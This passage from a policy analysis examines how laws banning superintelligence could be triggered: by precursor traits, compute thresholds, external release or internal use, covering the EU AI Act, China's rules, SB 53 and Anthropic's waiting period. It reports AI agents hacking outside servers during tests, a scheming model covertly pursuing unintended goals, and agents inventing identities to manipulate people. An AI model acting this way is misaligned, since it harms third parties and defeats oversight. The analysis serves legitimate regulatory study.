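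A court might avoid that result by looking at the rest of the bill. The sponsors want to pause advanced AI temporarily and then let companies with federal permission resume. If every leading model is under a permanent ban because it can hack or deceive, companies would have very little to resume. American courts try not to read one part of a statute in a way that makes another part pointless. Under the September 3 summary, the new department would also supervise the "removal" of dangerous abilities such as unauthorized cyberattacks, but it would supervise destruction only for superintelligence itself. That suggests the sponsors expected developers to repair a model with a dangerous trait. But a company needs to possess a model to repair it, so the bill would have to exempt supervised repair from the ban on possession.

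The official summary of the introduced bill describes self-modification as a warning sign, according to Stan. A law that used traits as warning signs would be much milder. A trait could lead to an inspection, a report or a halt to further training, and the 20-year sentence could apply only to someone who ignored the resulting order. The list of traits could be long and cautious, because a false alarm would delay a developer by some weeks rather than send anyone to prison.

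### What the sponsors want and what their critics fear

The sponsors would probably not see the bill's breadth as a flaw. They argue in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, that companies are losing control of their current models. They cite the hacking incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted, and complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. The incidents happened during the companies' own tests, which probably explains why the bill covers internal deployment. Some AI company employees support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

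The announcement also describes the bill as holding companies to their word. Meta and OpenAI have said they would stop development if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment. Casar told Roll Call that no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. But the companies' promises applied only if safeguards fell behind. The traits listed in the bill cover only what a model can do, so the bill would ban a model with a dangerous ability even if its safeguards were excellent. Drafters who want to keep the companies' condition would have to define adequate safeguards, which is difficult, and decide who judges them.

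Schlangen's broader complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Any preventive law does that, including the law on drunk driving. The complaint is stronger against banning traits only loosely connected to the feared harm. A system that helps a stranger design a nerve agent is dangerous in itself, but one that speeds up AI research may not be, and the case for banning it depends on a prediction about its successors.

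In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects mainly to a ban that is permanent and unilateral. He wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, until people better understand how to regulate AI and make it do what they intend. He was reacting to the September 3 announcement and to a post on X claiming that all AI development in the United States would stop. That claim overstates the bill as introduced.

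The objection to a permanent ban is stronger for the precursor traits than for superintelligence. People could learn to contain a model that hacks, and a permanent ban on possessing one would also deprive defenders of a tool they already use to find flaws. Congress could let the department remove a trait from the list, or make each listing expire unless the department renews it. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic rules would take effect without them. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause on those terms.

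### The pause and its countable line

The temporary pause would begin at once. It covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to Stan, so applying it requires no judgment about intelligence. It would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and the department's rules would require them to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

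The pause's limit is ten times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose in their treaty, so a company could train an equivalent of DeepSeek-R1 under the pause but not under the treaty. But the precursor ban, at least as Schlangen describes it, has no minimum size, so the same model could still be illegal if it displayed a precursor trait.

The three kinds of definition differ most in what they require as proof and in the mistakes they produce:

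| What the law names | Earliest proof of a violation | Mistake to expect |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome, such as beating people at most tasks | A test of the finished system, or papers showing an attempt | The ban applies too late |
| A precursor trait, such as the ability to hack | The first test or incident that reveals the trait | The ban covers useful models that happen to have the trait |
| A proxy, such as 10²⁵ operations | A plan or a meter reading, before any test | The ban covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones |

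Naming both the finished system and the signs that lead to it makes sense because each approach makes different mistakes, but the sanctions should then differ too. A count of operations is good enough evidence to stop a training run, but poor evidence that anyone deserves 20 years in prison. The bill's condition for ending the pause is also weaker than the limit itself. Being "fully staffed" depends on money and appointments, so a government that never filled the posts could prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

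### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In early November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Reason found that the act mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

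Engineers at AI companies already use models to write training code, so a law that defined this as recursive self-improvement would forbid ordinary work. At the other extreme, an AI system could design, train and test its successor, which would do the same in turn, with no person making any decisions. Narayanan calls this closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing thresholds, superintelligence or harm thresholds. On this view, people need not check every task as long as they remain involved at enough points to keep control.

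A clause on these lines might read:

> No person may begin a training run if an AI system chose the model's design, data and training method, unless a qualified employee has reviewed those choices and recorded the reasons for approving them.

This clause names a practice, so a prosecutor could prove a violation from the company's records on the day the run began, without measuring how intelligent the system was. Laboratories where AI does a quarter of the research could continue if people still made the main decisions. The clause would not prevent a human-led project from reaching superintelligence, so it could supplement a ban but not replace one.

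A rule that takes effect only when the last human leaves the loop depends on the quality of human review. One tired employee could approve hundreds of runs without understanding them, and the records would show nothing wrong. The law would have to limit how many runs one person may approve, or let an inspector question reviewers about their decisions. The rule might also take effect too late. GovAI warns that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less, which would leave inspectors little time to enforce it.

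## Writing a trigger at external release

A ban that applies at release is the easiest kind to enforce. If a company opens a superintelligent system to customers, it will have announced the system, posted prices and signed contracts, and thousands of people can testify that they used it. Regulators can prove the violation without searching a data center or persuading an employee to talk. The model is also finished, so examiners can test the version that customers get, with its filters and instructions in place.

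Most product law applies at sale for the same reasons, but regulators of the most dangerous products start earlier. In the United States, a drug company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the tests. An aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before a new design first flies. These rules take effect when an untested product first puts somebody at risk. Lawmakers who have borrowed from product law to regulate AI have mostly taken only the rule about sale.

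### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, regulates AI much as older European laws regulate toys and machinery. The developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, comes under the Act by "placing" the model "on the market". As Pistillo explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), this means making the model available in the Union for the first time as part of a business, even if nobody pays for it. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so a free trial for one company in Lyon would probably count.

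The European Union's AI Act mostly does not cover work done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, and Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. If a ban on superintelligence kept these exclusions, a company could describe everything it did before the first sale as research.

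The Act is less clear about whether it covers a company's own use of a model. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus the software that lets people use it. A developer can bring a system under the Act by "putting into service", which includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union", but the Act has no matching phrase for models. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, adds that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

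Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, calls the question open but thinks the Act covers most internal use. Staff rarely use a model without connecting it to files, code or other tools. Those connections make it part of a system, and the company puts that system into service by using it in the Union. On Pistillo's reading of Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market too. The Commission, the EU's executive, has also listed a model "used for internal processes" among its examples of placing on the market. Pistillo concedes that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and would erase most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

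The argument is weaker still for companies outside the Union. A Californian company whose staff use a model only in San Francisco has not put it into service in the Union. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, so sending the results to colleagues in Paris might bring the model under the Act. A ban on superintelligence should not depend on where people use a model's output.

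The Act's duties also begin before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 apply the duties to a qualifying model from the start of pretraining through every later stage, including changes after it goes on sale. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has abilities that could create risks across the whole market, which it calls systemic risk. According to *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has such abilities or foreseeably might have them. A company that has reserved the chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP knows before the run starts that the model will pass the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before there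 is a model to test.

A drafter could copy this arrangement, in which release decides whether the law applies and the duties then cover the model's whole life. It works well for a developer that plans to sell, because it has to keep records and assess risks from the first day. A developer that never intends to sell has much less reason to comply. The Commission's powers are also limited to the market. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but none of these measures stops a training run. Under the timetable in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including with fines, from August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

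Article 5 of the AI Act also bans some systems outright, such as those that manipulate people in harmful ways. It forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of these systems. Adding superintelligence to that list would be the simplest way to ban it in Europe. The ban would then apply when a developer released the system or used it itself in the Union, but a company could still train and test the system there.

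### China's measures on public services

China's rules apply at a similar point and more clearly exclude AI that is not offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on August 15. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities.

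Release is a sensible trigger for these rules because they mainly concern what the public reads and sees, and a model used only inside the laboratory cannot mislead the public. The rules also cover training to a limited extent, since a provider must have trained its model on data from lawful sources. But a Chinese laboratory that built a superintelligent system for its own research, or for a few industrial partners, would probably fall outside them. The rules do not define "the public", so it is hard to tell how many partners a laboratory could supply before they applied.

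### American proposals for approval and blocking

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The bill's main control applies after development, although the press release carried by Targeted News Service is headed "Guardrails on Frontier Development". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the bill as a licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would test models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones. They think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, Schiff will have to introduce it again.

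The MONITOR Act's license requirement would become a ban at release if the regulator had to refuse approval to any superintelligent system. Examiners would have a complete model to examine, and they would decide before any customer had it. This timing matters most for models with published weights, which nobody can recall.

Anthropic proposed something close to this in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes a framework under which the government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and impose fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. They address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated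 AI research. The framework is still only a proposal, and Anthropic would have to obey the rules.

Blocking deployment works better against some of those risks than others. Criminals who want help with a virus generally need access to the model, so blocking its release keeps it from them. A company that wants to automate AI research can run the model on its own servers without releasing it, so if "deployment" means release, the government would have nothing to block. The framework's security rules would cover the company's whole development environment, but they are aimed at attacks from outside and inside the company and would not stop the company itself from using the model this way.

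In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs. He wants regulators to test them as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and to block or reverse the release of those that fail. But he writes that the most powerful systems may one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. Superintelligence would presumably be such a system, and laws on plutonium apply to possession, before any sale. In November 2026 Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training.

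OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 uses the same trigger but is weaker. It mainly requires a test before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's commentary on the proposal, says that CAISI could not block a model and that a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish its tests on time. Anyone drafting a rule that depends on an examination has to decide what happens if the examiner runs out of time. For ordinary models, it may be reasonable to let the release go ahead to avoid delay. For a possible superintelligence, the law should hold the model back until the examiner has finished, because a mistaken delay would last months but a mistaken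 release may be permanent.

### Building quickly and then pausing

Supporters of a late trigger can also argue that people will learn most about a superintelligent system once it exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this argument mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He opposes a permanent halt and, under many assumptions, recommends reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

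Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He supposes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching the system kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

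(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

The harder question is when to launch. Each year of delay gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom puts the number at 170,000 a day. He divides the wait into the years before the system exists and a deliberate pause after it is built. Before it exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can experiment on it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom expects very fast progress on safety for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is worth building the system sooner than would otherwise happen,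 so that the period of fast progress can begin.

A rule at release would allow that fast period, which a ban on training would prevent. In that respect, Bostrom's argument is a more precise version of Ball's complaint that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building some of it.

Bostrom also models tests during the pause, in which the chance that a system fails equals its true probability of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass each test four times out of five, and would pass three in a row more than half the time. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They are still useful, because it is better to launch soon after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures, and a fixed date can't be adjusted to the results. That favors a license decided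 on evidence over a statutory waiting period, provided the people who decide are willing to act on bad results.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption in Bostrom's models that the system stays harmless in the laboratory until someone launches it. He does consider that the world could become more dangerous as such systems approach, for example through new bioweapons or war, and shows that a higher death rate makes the best pause shorter. But if the system could escape, sabotage its own tests or be stolen, the day it came into existence might be the most dangerous one, and there would be less reason to hurry towards that day. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this general kind, though they were far weaker than the systems Bostrom has in mind.

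Bostrom also deliberately leaves future generations out of his figures. He cites his own 2003 work showing that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts everybody who might ever live, if the delays make extinction less likely. A drafter who gives future people any weight would accept a longer pause than his figures suggest.

The argument also does not support a permanent ban on release, since Bostrom wants people to launch the system eventually. A law that let companies build superintelligence but forbade its release forever would accept the danger of having the system while giving up most of the benefits. His argument fits a temporary hold that ends when the evidence is good enough, and someone must be able to enforce it. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

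### Access for selected partners

Bostrom says there may be no single moment of launch, because companies may deploy superintelligent systems gradually. That can make it difficult to apply a law that depends on such a moment. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners working on cyber defense, and whether that was a release depends on the law's wording.

A law that applied as soon as anyone outside the company had access would have covered Mythos Preview when the first partner got it. The EU's definition would probably also cover a model once a partner in the Union had access, even if that partner paid nothing, but a program limited to American partners would not place anything on the Union market. China's measures would probably not have applied to a comparable program in China, because a short list of security teams is not the public in any ordinary sense.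 Whether the MONITOR Act and Anthropic's framework would have covered Mythos Preview depends on what "release" and "deployment" mean in them. If the terms mean putting a product on general sale, neither would have covered it.

A drafter might want to exempt limited access because it can reduce the danger, since selected partners could repair their software before attackers had a model with the same abilities. A ban triggered by any first outside access would leave a company free to use a dangerous model for its own purposes but punish it for sharing the model with people who would use it to protect others. However, if the ban exempted partners, a company could give a superintelligent system to fifty banks, two governments and its own investors and still maintain that it had not released it.

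Counting users would not solve this. One partner with access to a superintelligent system might do more harm than a million customers with an ordinary chatbot. Drafters who want to allow defensive programs could require a permit for each partner and give the examiners the same access. A definition might then read:

> "Release" means giving any person other than the developer's employees the ability to use the system or obtain its weights, whether or not for payment. Release does not include access that the Agency has approved in writing or access for the Agency's examiners.

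The exemption for examiners is necessary because a developer would otherwise break the law by letting them test the model. The clause also has to define whether contractors, parent companies and subsidiaries count as outsiders. If all of them do, a company could hardly run a data center, since outside technicians often work there. If none of them do, a company could give customers access by hiring them as consultants. A workable rule would exempt a contractor only for work done on the developer's own equipment and under the developer's supervision.

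For a rule at release, a partner program at least produces a date that outsiders can check. Steidler (2026), in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, writes that Anthropic brought the model to the Trump administration's attention on April 7. If the administration first heard of it then, Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for six weeks.

### Selling the results and keeping the model

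A developer can make money from a model without giving anyone else access to it. Suppose a company secretly builds a superintelligent system, uses it to trade shares, design drugs and write software, and sells the drugs and software under its own name. Its customers never use the model directly, and the company has not released it under the definition above. But the system may affect far more people than a chatbot would.

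The EU's Recital 97 is useful here because it exempts internal processes only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others. A drafter could turn this into a second way of triggering the ban:

> A developer also releases a system by selling a product or service that the developer could not supply without it.

That would cover the drug company, since it could not have designed the drugs itself. It would be harder to apply to software, because the company could argue that its engineers would have written the same program more slowly. It would be harder still to apply to a company that uses one model to build a better one and sells only the better one. The sale might count as releasing the first model too, but by then the company would already have used the first model for the research that worries most supporters of a ban.

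If a developer sells nothing, the definition never applies. A state laboratory might build a system for military planning, or a company might use one only to improve its successors and tell investors that a product will follow. The research prototype in the OpenAI incident was an internal-only model, so this is already an ordinary way to work. A release ban would give companies a reason to do more of it, because they could still legally keep a system they weren't allowed to sell.

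### How long models stay private

The delay between a model's first use inside a company and its release is the least time for which a release rule leaves the model unregulated. Companies announce release dates but rarely publish the day on which staff began to use a model, so outsiders can measure the gap only in a few cases. Pistillo cites OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4, which staff could use for six months before its public release in March 2023. The 2026 cases mostly give partial intervals:

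| Model | Earliest dated use or test | Access outside the company | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Selected partners, announced April 7 | 42 days to partners; no general release of this version |
| OpenAI's research prototype | June 26, 2026, in hacking tests | None; staff locked it down by July 23 | At least 27 days; no release planned |
| Claude models behind the lattice findings | By November 16, 2026 | Still unreleased on November 30 | At least 14 days |

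These figures do not show a trend. Only Mythos Preview has known start and end dates for internal use, and the end date is the start of a partner program. The other 2026 intervals are minimums, because the models were already in use before the first published date. The dates for the prototype also come from tests, which a law might not count as use. The developers of 2025 models published still less about when internal use began, and it would be a mistake to treat GPT-4's six months as typical of them.

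A rule on release would probably lengthen the time companies use models internally before releasing them. Companies have a commercial incentive to sell a good model quickly, which a slow or uncertain approval process would weaken. A company waiting for approval could keep using the model for its own research. If the law banned release outright, the company's staff could use a superintelligent system for as long as they liked. A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring the company to apply for approval before internal use begins, but the trigger would then no longer be release.

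Consumer safety groups have come to a similar view. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other organizations, including Consumer Reports, wrote to the US Senate to ask for binding federal standards and more scrutiny of AI models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

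## Writing a trigger on internal use

A rule that applies when a developer starts using its own model has to define use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Access alone is enough. If a company gives 300 engineers logins on Monday and the first of them tries the model on Wednesday, the company deployed it on Monday, and the list of accounts shows the date. A drafter should probably drop "exclusively", because a company that also shared the model with one bank could argue that the definition no longer applied.

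The primer predicted that companies would keep more of their best systems private, some for as long as they were in use. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labor, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Keeping it private also reveals less to competitors. OpenAI's research prototype was a private model of this kind, though companies have also held models back for safety reasons.

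### Two dangers of private use

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two scenarios. In one, a company unknowingly uses a "scheming" system, which covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, to do AI research or even to replace safety researchers. This work gives the system access to computers, data and its successor models. The people most likely to notice a problem may have handed the checking over to the system causing it.

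In the other scenario, the system does what its owners ask. A company whose internal models rapidly improve one another could gain power that no government or competitor knows about. According to the primer, this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

A rule that reduces one of these dangers can increase the other. If a government let a single laboratory use a superintelligent system under close supervision, the supervisors might catch it scheming, but the laboratory would have the private advantage described in the second scenario. A ban on all internal use avoids this conflict only if it also binds the government's own projects. The primer notes that its concerns would remain if AI companies merged with government projects.

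### A model that helps build its successor

Internal use can lead to superintelligence through a feedback loop. Staff use a new model to write training code, plan experiments and analyze results, so the next model arrives sooner. If that model is better at the same work, the one after it arrives sooner still. A company can repeat this cycle several times before it releases anything.

A ban that names only superintelligence would not cover the earlier models in the loop. Suppose a company's fifth model is the first to qualify. A ban at internal use would cover that model from its first day of use, but the company would already have legally used the first four to build it. To slow the loop, the law would have to restrict the use of models that fall short of superintelligence, probably by naming the ability to speed up AI research as a precursor trait.

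The best public evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

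METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Based on all its evidence, METR estimated about two, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

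The estimate covers only scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely these track wider ability. Anthropic's models are also approaching the top of some of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. Without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

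Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the research itself must be going for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on the computation spent on training multiplied by how efficiently the training uses it. If both used to contribute equally to progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast. Improving efficiency takes both labor and computation for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor increases, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor.

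Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models. Squaring the speed-up also magnifies any error in it. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same arithmetic gives less than three times the labor. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

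### A threshold of twice the old speed

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

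Anthropic's earlier public account was more confident than its private one that progress had not doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate slightly under two and accepted that the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

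A drafter could not safely base a criminal penalty on such a number, because the threshold of two lies inside METR's confidence interval and a different choice of method would put the company on the other side of it. The number would work better as a trigger for a milder duty, such as a waiting period. The company would then have to show that it was still below the threshold, though it would also control most of the evidence.

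### Duties to report and a vetoed prohibition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of its models. It must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

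Under SB 53, internal use therefore triggers a duty to report but not a ban. A company that reported an alarming assessment could keep using the model, provided it followed its own framework. The law defines catastrophic risk by particular kinds of harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control, that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Faster AI research is not on that list, so a company could repeatedly use its models to build better ones without having to report it, unless it judged that doing so made one of the listed harms more likely. If progress is twice as fast as before, each quarterly report covers what used to be six months of progress.

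New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws rely on disclosure, and neither forbids a company to use its own model.

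In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from using a very large model internally or releasing it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The bill made an exception for purposes exclusively related to training or reasonably evaluating the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards but would let a new regulator block dangerous models. That power could prohibit internal use only if the regulator could block a model that its developer was not offering to anyone outside the company.

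Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws and found that, in most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. Such wording may be enough for an agency that wants to ask questions, but a ban with prison sentences should not depend on a broad reading of "deploy", particularly since SB 53 limits the word to giving a third party access. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids the problem by forbidding deployment "internally or externally".

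### Amodei's waiting period

The framework Anthropic proposed in June applied at deployment. By November, its chief executive wanted the law to apply much earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to slow the frontier as a whole. The plan would also let the government block risky training.

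According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommends a speed limit on internal use, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. It also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and used the extra time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

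Amodei does not want a ban and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals for regulation were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think they are too weak.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of rapid AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. By comparison, Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The delay is short because the company continues its research with the best model it has already deployed, which is only slightly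 weaker than the new one. The 126-day figure depends on the forecasting model's assumptions, but this reason for the short delay is hard to avoid. A longer delay would require a much longer wait or limits on the older models as well, and staff already depend on those every day.

The exact wording of Anthropic's promise, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes and attacks as hopelessly inadequate, also shows how hard it is to write a trigger on use:

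- The 14 days begin "after training" the model. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before the final one existed, and a literal reader could conclude that the wait would not apply to such a version.
- The promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The company has to decide which models do, and nobody outside can see the models it is comparing.
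- During the wait, the company may not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". If an engineer asks it to fix a fault in software that every training run uses, the aim is a repair, but the next model may finish sooner as a result.

Some vagueness is workable in a voluntary promise because the company that wrote it also interprets it. If a statute used these words, each company's lawyers would interpret them differently. Legislators could fix the first gap by starting the wait when the developer saves any checkpoint that meets the definition, and the second by letting the regulator decide which models count.

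### Where testing ends and use begins

The third gap is the hardest to close because it turns on purpose, and a ban on superintelligence would face the same difficulty. People need to run a system to learn whether the ban applies to it, so the law has to allow some testing. The simplest clause would be:

> No person may use a superintelligent system except to test it.

Even if OpenAI's prototype had been superintelligent, that exemption would have covered the runs behind the July incident, because they were tests of hacking ability. SB 1047's exception for "reasonable" evaluation might have led to a different result, since a prosecutor could have argued that a test with such poor isolation was unreasonable. The case would then have depended on whether a jury agreed.

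SB 53 contains a narrower exception. A company has to report some kinds of deception by a model against the company's controls, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A similar exception in a ban would depend on whether the testers meant to produce what happened. OpenAI's testers wanted to see hacking, but not an attack on a stranger's servers, so the exception would probably not have covered the break-in. It would still have covered everything up to the break-in, when the company could have stopped the test.

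Having outsiders run the tests would not solve this either. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a separate incident in which agents invented human identities to manipulate people during a security evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Most of what a laboratory does with a new model mixes testing and use:

| Activity | Why a company would call it testing | Why a regulator might call it use |
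|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a fixed exam on isolated computers | Staff keep only the scores | The isolation may fail, as it did in July |
| Questioning a checkpoint to debug a training run | Staff want to know whether the run is broken | Staff may adopt the model's suggestions for fixing it |
| Safety research on the model | The model is the thing under study | The findings may help to build a stronger model |
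| Safety research by the model | The aim is better safeguards | The model is doing the researchers' work |
| A trial in daily work | Some faults appear only in real tasks | The company keeps the work |

Safety research falls on both sides of the line between studying a model and using it as a researcher. Some researchers examine the model's internal workings, while others ask it to design better safeguards, as in the primer's first scenario. The results may also be useful for other purposes, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. A company could therefore stretch an exemption for "safety research" nearly as far as it wanted.

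It is easier to prove what a company did with a model's output, and which computers the model could reach, than why staff were running it. A clause could rely on those facts:

> "Use" means running the system for any purpose except a registered test. A registered test is one that the developer has reported to the Agency in advance, that runs on computers with no connection to any others, and whose results staff use only to assess or correct the system itself. The exception ends as soon as the system acts on any other computer.

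Under this definition, OpenAI's exception would have ended by July 5, when responders found that the agents had compromised one of the company's own systems. Restarting the tests on July 7, four days before the break-in began, would have been a violation. A prosecutor would not need to show that anyone meant to use the model for profit.

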